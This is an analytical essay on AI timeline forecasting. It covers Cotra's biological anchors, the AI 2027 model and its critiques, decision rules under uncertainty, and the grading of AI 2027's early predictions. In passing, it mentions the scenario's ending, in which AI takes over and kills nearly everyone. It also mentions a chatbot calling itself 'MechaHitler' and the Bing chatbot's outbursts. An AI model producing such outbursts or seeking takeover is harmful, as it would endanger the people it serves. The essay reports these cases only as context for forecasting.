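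Yudkowsky's historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010 and to make human-level AI possible. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky also cited Charles Platt's half-serious law that AI forecasts always put the breakthrough thirty years away, as Cotra's forecast did.

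The energy analogy shows that two systems can use the same resource without having similar abilities, but not that computation is as poor a guide as energy. By 2020 researchers had found that language models improved in a regular way with more training computation, which was a good reason to measure progress in FLOP. But this pattern could not show how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra used the brain to estimate that amount, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against this step.

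Platt's law is weaker evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, replied that past forecasts don't fit the law very closely, and that "a few decades" may have been a good answer for the past few decades. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that the biological anchors report was the foundation's only one with a median about thirty years away; another report gave a much later date, and a third a much earlier one. If people at the foundation had been drawn to thirty years, we would expect the other reports to give similar dates.

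### Can the estimate serve as a bound?

Karnofsky's main defence was that the report sets rough limits on the date instead of picking one. On his blog, Cold Takes, he argued that AI models would probably match the brain in size within a decade or so, and that the computation needed would probably become affordable this century, even on very high estimates. In his view, once a project can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, someone will either succeed that way or find a cheaper method, which would only bring the date forward.

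Like Drexler's argument about the rod computer, this one depends on a brute-force design working, and that is its weak point. Yudkowsky suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop helping at roughly the level people expected of GPT-4. AI systems have since gone far beyond that level, mostly with networks descended from the same design. His doubt now looks too strong, but companies also changed how they train the networks and let them reason for longer, so nobody has tested the exact method he had in mind.

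The defence also changes how we should score the forecast. If 2050 is a rough upper limit, transformative AI in 2030 would be consistent with it. But Cotra considered this reading in her report. She agreed that an easier route might be found first, thought that unforeseen obstacles might cause delays, and treated her result as a rough central estimate. Arrival in 2030 would therefore count against her median, even if Karnofsky's upper limit held.

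In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander replied to the charge that Cotra had ignored new methods. He argued that a computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, though this would take vastly more computation than exists. A cleverer Go program is then a more efficient way to do something already possible, so it counts as algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model includes.

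That is a fair reply, but it makes algorithmic progress a very broad category, covering both the invention of deep learning and small improvements to existing networks. Yudkowsky tested the assumption by applying it to the past. If better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years, someone using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a top Go professional in 2016, with about 8 to 16 times as much computation. In 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with many layers, and he found the idea absurd. This was a good reason to suspect that Cotra's rate was too slow.

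### The input that failed

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumptions of Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the enormous growth in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer, but her largest error by far was about algorithmic progress.

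Researchers combine hardware and algorithms in a measure called *effective compute*. If a company uses twice as much computation and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow about 3.6 times a year, but the measured rate was about 10.7 times. Most of the gap comes from algorithms, which improved by a factor of 3.0 a year instead of about 1.3. This accounts for a factor of 2.3, and everything else accounts for about 1.3.

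These yearly differences compound quickly. The table shows how much less computation a fixed task would need after five years at various rates. It includes estimates from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

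| Assumption | Halving time | Improvement over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, short-horizon and genome anchors | 3 years | 3 times |
| Middle of Cotra's main range | 2.5 years | 4 times |
| Cotra, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors | 2 years | 6 times |
| The image-recognition study she relied on | 16 months | 13 times |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 20 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 180 times |
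| Epoch AI's rate of 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 243 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 4,100 times |

If the computation needed halves every 2.5 years, a task that took 100 units in 2020 would take 25 in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency instead tripled every year, the task would take less than half a unit. The measured range is very wide, but even its slow end implies an efficiency gain over five years more than three times as large as Cotra's fastest assumption does.

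Cotra also capped the total improvement possible by 2100 at a factor of 100 for the short-horizon anchor and 1,000 for the medium one. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 each year, they would reach the first cap in a little over four years and the second in a little over six. Correcting the rate but keeping these caps would therefore still have given a date that was too late.

Cotra's main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to reach the same accuracy. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because image recognition had clear benchmarks, whereas researchers could not work directly on a goal nobody had reached. This was sensible, but it pushed her estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ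 by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, with little room left for improvement.

Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought the elaborate model really depended on one or two numbers, quoted this warning in an early critique. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also noticed that she had used a fixed rate of improvement for each anchor, which made the overall forecast too confident. Like Kelvin, she had allowed a very wide range for some quantities but almost none for the most important one.

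### How faster growth changes the anchors

The anchors matter less than they seem to. The next table starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and shows when effective compute would reach each anchor if it grew at a constant rate. It ignores Cotra's limits on spending and algorithms, so the dates are not her forecasts.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
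| Network, short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Network, long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10 trillion, but at the faster rate they are only about 12 years apart. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. Davidson's version, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When Crox replaced that version's inputs with Epoch AI's, the median became 2030.

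Alexander also argues that recent evidence rules out a horizon of seconds, since AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and still have not transformed the world. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a network needs for useful feedback in training, with the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. A network could learn mostly from short exercises and still manage long tasks. And if effective compute has not reached 10³¹ FLOP, the short-horizon anchor doesn't predict transformative AI yet.

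### Was the structure ever tested?

Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's forecast was good and that one bad input made the date wrong. That is plausible, but his evidence supports some parts of the structure much better than others. Cotra was right that more computation would drive most of the progress after 2020, and that companies would pay for it. According to Alexander, the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Cotra was "directionally right" if that means right about the main source of progress.

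Nobody can measure how many years off her date was until transformative AI arrives, or fails to arrive for a long time. Alexander thinks 2050 is no longer plausible because most people who follow the subject now expect an earlier date, and he notes that Crox's 2030 fits current opinion. But 2030 is also a forecast, and agreement among forecasters does not show which date is right.

Correcting the inputs afterwards is also less convincing here than it was for the climate projections, because nobody can measure algorithmic progress as directly as greenhouse gases. Researchers infer it from how well AI systems perform with a given amount of computation, so the estimate includes any improvement in performance that hardware does not explain. A model with such an input will tend to fit past progress even if its structure is wrong.

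A single number may also not be able to represent algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, with an older kind of network called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used. An improvement worth a factor of 5 in a small experiment may therefore be worth much more in a large one, so no fixed factor converts 2020 FLOP into 2026 FLOP. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that old methods could not match new ones with a modest amount of extra computation.

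A further problem is that users can choose their own inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, has recalled adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet to his own views soon after she published it and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, people may be choosing the date first and finding numbers to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his mind. Both can be right, because the model's structure did little to settle the date in 2020 but showed people which quantities to argue about. One of those quantities turned out to be measurable within a few years, which made the model worth pursuing even for someone with good reason not to accept its median.

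The claim that biology can indicate how much computation is enough for transformative AI, which Yudkowsky attacked, is still the least tested part of the forecast. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year, it passed the lifetime anchor around 2025 without anything like a second Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected. The other anchors cover such a wide range that they would be consistent with transformative AI arriving at almost any time between 2028 and 2037. There would be strong evidence against them only if effective compute passed the evolution anchor and AI was still not transformative.

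## The AI 2027 timeline model and the dispute over using it

Cotra had to guess how much computation a transformative AI would need. By 2025, forecasters could instead extrapolate from AI systems' past performance. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, did this in the timeline forecast for AI 2027, a scenario they released that April. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading AI company in early 2027 and outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of the year. In the ending they thought more likely, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

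The writers considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year for all this to happen (their *mode*), but their medians were later. The mode and median differ because such an AI could arrive decades later than expected but only a year or two earlier.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, timed people on software and research tasks and then gave AI models the same tasks. The models nearly always completed the shortest tasks and failed more often on longer ones. METR fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results and read off the task length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, this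 was 15 minutes. METR's 50% horizons are roughly five times as long.

Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every 7 months. From 2024 onward it doubled about every 3.5 months, though METR had only a few models from that period.

A horizon depends on which people METR timed. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code, because they had never seen the code. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might therefore take a staff member between 3 and 12 minutes. METR also averages only the times of people who finish, so a task that most people fail can still count as short.

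### Extending the trend

The forecast's target was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research about 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated its arrival in two ways. Eli Lifland was one of the scenario's main writers, and Nikola Jurkovic also worked part-time at METR. Their simpler method has five steps:

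1. Start with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Lifland's median was 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
3. Choose how long a doubling takes at first, with a median of 4.5 months, and whether later doublings take less time, the same time or more.
4. Calculate when the horizon reaches the threshold. Add about 4 months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about 1 because companies have better models than they release.
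5. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

A computer repeated these steps thousands of times, each time drawing most of the numbers from ranges the forecasters had chosen. Some ranges were enormous. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years, partly because real projects lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. His median arrival date was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

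Lifland estimated that algorithms would improve 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder as with people alone. He and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, which the coder would not speed up. Overall progress would then be (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

### Doublings that get shorter

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, even without help from AI. They called this growth *superexponential*, meaning faster than exponential.

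Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the length of the first doubling, and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Then *n* doublings take

t = T₀[1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] = T₀[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α.

After *n* doublings the horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ. Solving the first equation for *n* and substituting gives

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which it reaches at t = T₀/α. With the forecast's values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this is 45 months after March 2025, or December 2028. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential. It leaves out the research speed-up and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

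| Months after March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 65 minutes |
| 22.5 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 40.5 | 128 hours | 470 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After nine months the curves are still too close for any test to tell apart, but after three years they differ by a factor of about 155. The shape of the curve also determines how much the threshold matters. Jurkovic's threshold is a horizon of 1.5 months and Lifland's is 10 years, which is more than 80 times longer. The exponential curve reaches the first after about 45 months and the second after about 73, a gap of about 28 months. The superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, a gap of eight months.

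The starting horizon, H₀, has no effect on when the curve becomes infinite, because the formula for that time, T₀/α, does not include it. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability that doublings are already getting shorter, because he thinks the argument for shortening doublings is stronger for long tasks. This is reasonable, but the April model did not link that probability to the starting horizon.

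Lifland and Jurkovic argued that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few extra skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may be harder. They were unsure whether this applied to AI. The 10% figure roughly matches their guess that going from a week to a year is about half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because each step takes five or six doublings and six cuts of 10% nearly halve the time. Lifland later told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the choice was crude and had just seemed "roughly reasonable".

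### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland had more confidence in a more complicated method. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that people had worked on for up to eight hours. He and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human on it, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap between that AI and a superhuman coder. The table gives their median estimates and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

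| What the AI still has to learn or achieve | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
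| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians does not give the median of the total. The simulation then shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland's median date was December 2028, while FutureSearch's forecasters got January 2032 from the same model. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives their overall median, which accounts for factors outside the model, as November 2033.

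The method makes it easy to see where forecasters disagree. Lifland thought that an AI able to do month-long tasks with good feedback would soon learn to do them without that feedback, while FutureSearch estimated a year and a half. But nobody can check most of these numbers, since they describe how a future system will improve. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people have often listed the gaps between a test and a real job, then found more once AI had closed those. The reply there was that earlier tests had been much further from real work. That may be true, but people once thought a computer would need general intelligence to play chess well.

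### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, the computational physicist who had criticised the diamondoid-bacteria scenario, published a long examination of the forecast and its code. Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication.

titotal objected that the simulation varied the doubling time and the threshold but set α to exactly 0.1 in every superexponential run. An α of 0.05 would move the date of an infinite horizon from 45 months to 90, and 0.15 would move it to 30. Lifland had already added a range for α in an update that May, and it moved his median by only about a month. A range centred near the old value makes some runs faster and others slower, so the median hardly changes. It also leaves open whether this is the right kind of curve, which was titotal's larger objection.

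He also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, a test called a *backcast*. By his calculation, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The typical superexponential curve also fitted METR's past data badly when the research speed-ups were included.

Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a programming error that explains much of this. Let *m*₀ be the present speed-up from AI, *m*₁ the speed-up from a superhuman coder, and *x* the fraction of the way from one to the other. They had meant to use

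m = 1 + (m₀ − 1)[(m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]ˣ,

but the code used

m = m₀(m₁ / m₀)ˣ.

If *m*₀ is 1.1 and *m*₁ is 8.5, the intended speed-up halfway is 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Further into the past, as *x* becomes more negative, the intended formula approaches 1, the speed of researchers without AI, while the formula in the code approaches 0, as if researchers had made almost no progress before they had AI. A backcast before publication could have caught the error, which made the median about nine months too early.

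titotal found another problem in the RE-Bench step. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026. But the simulation never used this fit. It used date ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's extended to 2031. titotal at first accused them of hiding this, then withdrew the charge because a table in the write-up did give the ranges. Lifland defended the practice of adjusting a fit by judgment. That is often sensible, especially with so few data points, but the curve then provides much less support for the forecast than readers would assume.

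A graph on the AI 2027 website showed the horizon rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but the curve turned out not to come from the model. The team had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last. They shared versions of it online and compared new AI systems with it, but those comparisons did not test the model. Kokotajlo explained that using a real run of the model would have taken more time and that the approximation had seemed good enough. When Lifland plotted real runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the published curve was barely within their range. He said the newest AI systems would have been slightly above the correct curve instead of right on it, so the mistake had not exaggerated progress relative to the forecast.

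### Six curves

titotal's broadest argument was that METR's eleven data points could not settle the shape of the curve. He fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each, and both matched the data closely. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Worrall's point about free parameters applies to both curves.

He then drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Someone could defend each one by giving a reason to ignore or emphasise certain data points.

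| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth gradually speeds up | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

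The six curves are not equally plausible, and five of them reach both thresholds within about ten years. The table is a reason to doubt that superhuman coders are a century away, but it is much less helpful for choosing between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2035.

### What Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the public graph misrepresented the model and that the RE-Bench step might not belong in it. They also withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was, so correcting for them would probably weaken the case for such growth. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

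Lifland and Kokotajlo still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's updated models put the chance at roughly 25–40% by the end of that year. The two argued that even someone sure that doubling times would not shrink on their own should put it above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. They called their forecast the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to produce a better one. Publishing the model had let people such as titotal find its faults, which they could not have done if only a date had been published.

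That is a good reason to publish a model and keep improving it, but not to believe its result, since the best available forecast can still be bad. In Laudan's terms, Lifland and Kokotajlo showed that the model was worth pursuing, and titotal showed that people should not yet accept it.

People also disputed whether the model had produced the scenario's date. Kokotajlo said that the team first set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median when they began writing, based on general arguments and a very crude version of the later model. They then worked on the scenario and the forecasts at the same time. Lifland told Filan that moving the scenario by a year would have taken a lot of work, and that the forecast mainly explained their reasoning. He guessed elsewhere that the forecast had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

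The forecast was closer to a check that 2027 was not absurd, so readers who took it for an independent calculation of the date were mistaken. Still, the modelling changed its makers' minds. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, largely because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. Lifland's median for AGI, which here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, moved from 2032 to 2031.

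### How the model changed

Lifland's May 2025 update moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks and gaps method's median from December 2028 to March 2030. Most of the change came from accounting for diminishing returns. The April model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast from then on. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Lifland gave Filan the example of an AI that speeds up research a million times but improves algorithms very little because they are already nearly perfect when it arrives.

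In December 2025 the project replaced the model. The new version measures progress in effective compute, the combination of hardware and algorithms that Crox had used to check Cotra's forecast. It allows progress to slow if companies cannot keep increasing their spending. Its simulation starts more than a decade in the past and uses history to estimate how quickly research returns diminish. The main milestone it forecasts is an *automated coder*, which could replace all of a company's human programmers but need not be 30 times as fast.

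The new model also shows more clearly when AI research would run away, with each gain coming faster than the last. Suppose that making software ten times as efficient multiplies the rate of research by 10ᴹ, because better AI chooses better experiments, and that the next tenfold gain requires 10ᵝ times as much accumulated research. Each tenfold gain then takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the one before. With invented values of 0.6 for M and 0.5 for β, this factor is about 0.79, so each step takes 21% less time. The mathematics is the same as for the shrinking doublings, but it uses two quantities that researchers can try to estimate. If M is smaller than β, each step takes longer than the one before, and research does not run away.

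The forecast still depends heavily on judgment. Lifland now puts a 90% probability on superexponential growth in the time horizon, double his earlier figure. His main reason is that an AI better than people at every task should succeed at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. In April 2025 he and Jurkovic mentioned this argument only in a note, and doubted that it worked under METR's definition. Even if it does work, it doesn't determine whether the horizon becomes infinite in 2028 or 2050. To set the rate, Lifland wrote down how hard he thought various increases in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the date, a sensible precaution against choosing numbers to match it. He gave the fit to past data only a little weight. When Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045,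 Lifland called the problem unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026, and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Kokotajlo had said in November that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the year previously given as most likely with a new median. Lifland's medians had also moved for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI, including the corrections to the model.

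The project has since looked for better measures. *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when coding will be automated. One of them uses *uplift*, or how much faster people code with AI. An automated coder's uplift is easier to estimate than its time horizon, and the result depends less on superexponential growth. But uplift has become hard to measure. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said programmers no longer wanted to give up their AI tools for an experiment.

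### Should anyone act on it?

titotal's strongest complaint was about people who made life decisions on the basis of the model. He thought a model should have strong conceptual support or match existing data before anyone relies on it in this way, and that AI 2027's did neither. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and advised people to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong.

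A writer who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but not the advice. He argued that people who ignore a bad model still rely on some model, because staying in the same job also assumes something about the future. He looked for people who had changed their lives because of AI 2027 and found fairly mild cases, such as saving less or putting off having children. He thought these were reasonable hedges, and that far more people were doing too little about AI than too much.

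He also doubted that robust plans always exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to influence the current government at once, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could work badly in both cases. A person who waits for better evidence may get it too late to use it. But he admitted that in politics a false alarm might do more harm than a missed warning, because it damages the credibility of those who raised it.

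Others asked which model titotal would use instead. One commenter replied that having no formal model can be better than having a bad one, and cited Paul Samuelson's predictions about the Soviet economy. In the 1961 edition of his textbook, Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984, or perhaps in 1997. The 1980 edition gave the dates as 2002 and 2012, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The commenter's other example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that politicians used to justify spending cuts. A spreadsheet error had left several countries out of an average, and critics found other problems with the calculation.

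These examples show that numbers can make a weak argument too persuasive, but not that AI 2027's forecast is such a case, or that people would have predicted the Soviet economy well by intuition. People without a formal model still have expectations, which can be just as wrong, but they are less likely to mistake those expectations for a scientific result.

### A rule for acting under uncertainty

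A simple rule makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that a forecast is right. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is right, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. Acting then has the higher expected value if

pB > (1 − p)C,

which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The numbers below are invented, except for the model's probabilities. Suppose a minor precaution has a B of 90 and a C of 10. It is worth taking if *p* is above 10%. That decision doesn't require a detailed model, only good reason to think the chance isn't tiny. The governance writer's hedges may be precautions of this kind.

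Suppose a university could redesign its computing degree for a world with superhuman coders by the end of 2027. If B is 55 and C is 45, it should act only if *p* is above 45%. In April 2025, Lifland's simpler model gave a probability of more than 50%, since its median was August 2027. After the May update, his models gave about 25–40%. A university that took *p* directly from the model would have begun the redesign in April and cancelled it soon afterwards, even though only the model's handling of diminishing returns and a few other assumptions had changed.

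The output of a model is the probability of the forecast if the model is sound. The rule needs the probability after allowing for the chance that the model is not sound. Suppose that the university's staff give the model a 20% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the probability at 5%. With the model's answer at 50%, they get

p = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The redesign has an expected value of +5 at a probability of 50% and −31 at 14%. The precaution with the 10% threshold would still be worth taking at 14%. The staff cannot learn how far to trust the simulation by running it more times, because every run shares the same structure. Lifland made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when his overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either of his models gave.

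The rule also covers the dispute about robust plans. Suppose that someone in AI policy is choosing between three plans, with these values:

| Plan | If AGI comes soon | If AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Influence policy now | 10 | 2 |
| Build expertise first | 1 | 8 |
| Do some of each | 6 | 6 |

Influencing policy now is best if the probability that AGI comes soon is above 50%, and building expertise is best if it is below about 29%. In between, doing some of each is best, so a person who knows only that the probability is around 40% can follow titotal's advice and still have the highest expected value. If the mixed plan were worth 5 in each case instead of 6, it would not be best at any probability, and the governance writer would be right that hedging means giving up some expected value. Some people would still choose it, because its worst outcome is better than that of either other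 plan.

Acting on a forecast can also harm people who had no say in the decision. One commenter worried that forecasts like AI 2027 would worsen US-China relations and make a war more likely. He considered such a war a greater danger in the next decade than an AI takeover. A government that counted only its own costs would set C too low and act when the probability was too low to justify it.

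## Checking AI forecasts before their main claims come due

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) mainly claims that AI will take over AI research and soon surpass people at every cognitive task. That claim has not come due, but the scenario begins in 2025, and its early chapters contain many smaller predictions that anyone can check now. The team tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", so they gave figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and more. Since February 2026 they have used these figures to estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and to adjust the scenario's later dates.

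### The pace multiplier

The method has four steps. Forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the scenario to match. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the pace so far as a multiplier:

m = (time the scenario takes to reach a value) / (time the world takes to reach it).

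If m is 1, events are keeping up with the scenario. If m is 0.5, they are taking twice as long.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so m = 2/6, or about 0.33. The project's own figure was 0.44. Early multipliers like this are sensitive to exact dates. Here, m is about 0.32 if "June" means 1 June and about 0.48 if it means 30 June.

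To adjust a later date, the forecaster divides the time from the start of the scenario to that date by m. The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and end after 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months. The table shows the results for several multipliers from the project's gradings.

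| Multiplier | Source | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scenario as written | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | Mean of individual predictions, February 2026 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | Average by category, February 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The project also expected companies to have trouble expanding their computing power and staff as fast as before, so it moved the dates in the last row to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

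### The February 2026 grading

The three multipliers below 1 in the table all come from the same 15 predictions. Seven of these concerned computing power, which had mostly grown as fast as predicted. Suppose those seven each scored 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, each scored 0.56. The average of all 15 would be 0.77, but the average of the five category averages would be 0.65. The project preferred to average by category because it is less sure of what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than of how much companies will have. The reason is sensible, but the choice moves the end of takeoff by up to 11 months.

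Individual results varied widely. In the scenario, AI scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the website. As far as most readers knew, these were the same prediction, so anyone who relied on the website's curve would have thought progress was disappointing.

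The project judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents that book travel or order food appeared in 2025 but few people used them, while coding agents became much more useful. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as the Bing chatbot's outbursts of 2023. The project could not decide whether xAI's chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" counted as one, because users had partly provoked it.

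*Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so events would have had to move faster than most of the team expected to keep up with it. A multiplier below 1 therefore does not mean that the writers were wrong about their own expectations.

### A slower pace or a fixed delay?

The project's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research had a multiplier of only 0.17. Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed this mostly to a mistaken starting point. They now thought AI was helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario, though its contribution had since grown about as fast as they expected.

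Suppose a scenario has AI making research 1.10 times as fast at the start, with that figure rising by 0.02 a month. In reality, the figure starts at 1.00 and rises at the same rate. After six months it has reached 1.12, which the scenario reached after one month, so the multiplier m is 1/6, or 0.17. After a year m is 7/12, or 0.58, and after two years it is 19/24, or 0.79. Reality is always five months behind the scenario, yet m keeps rising as if progress were speeding up. Using m to stretch the rest of the timeline would therefore exaggerate the delay.

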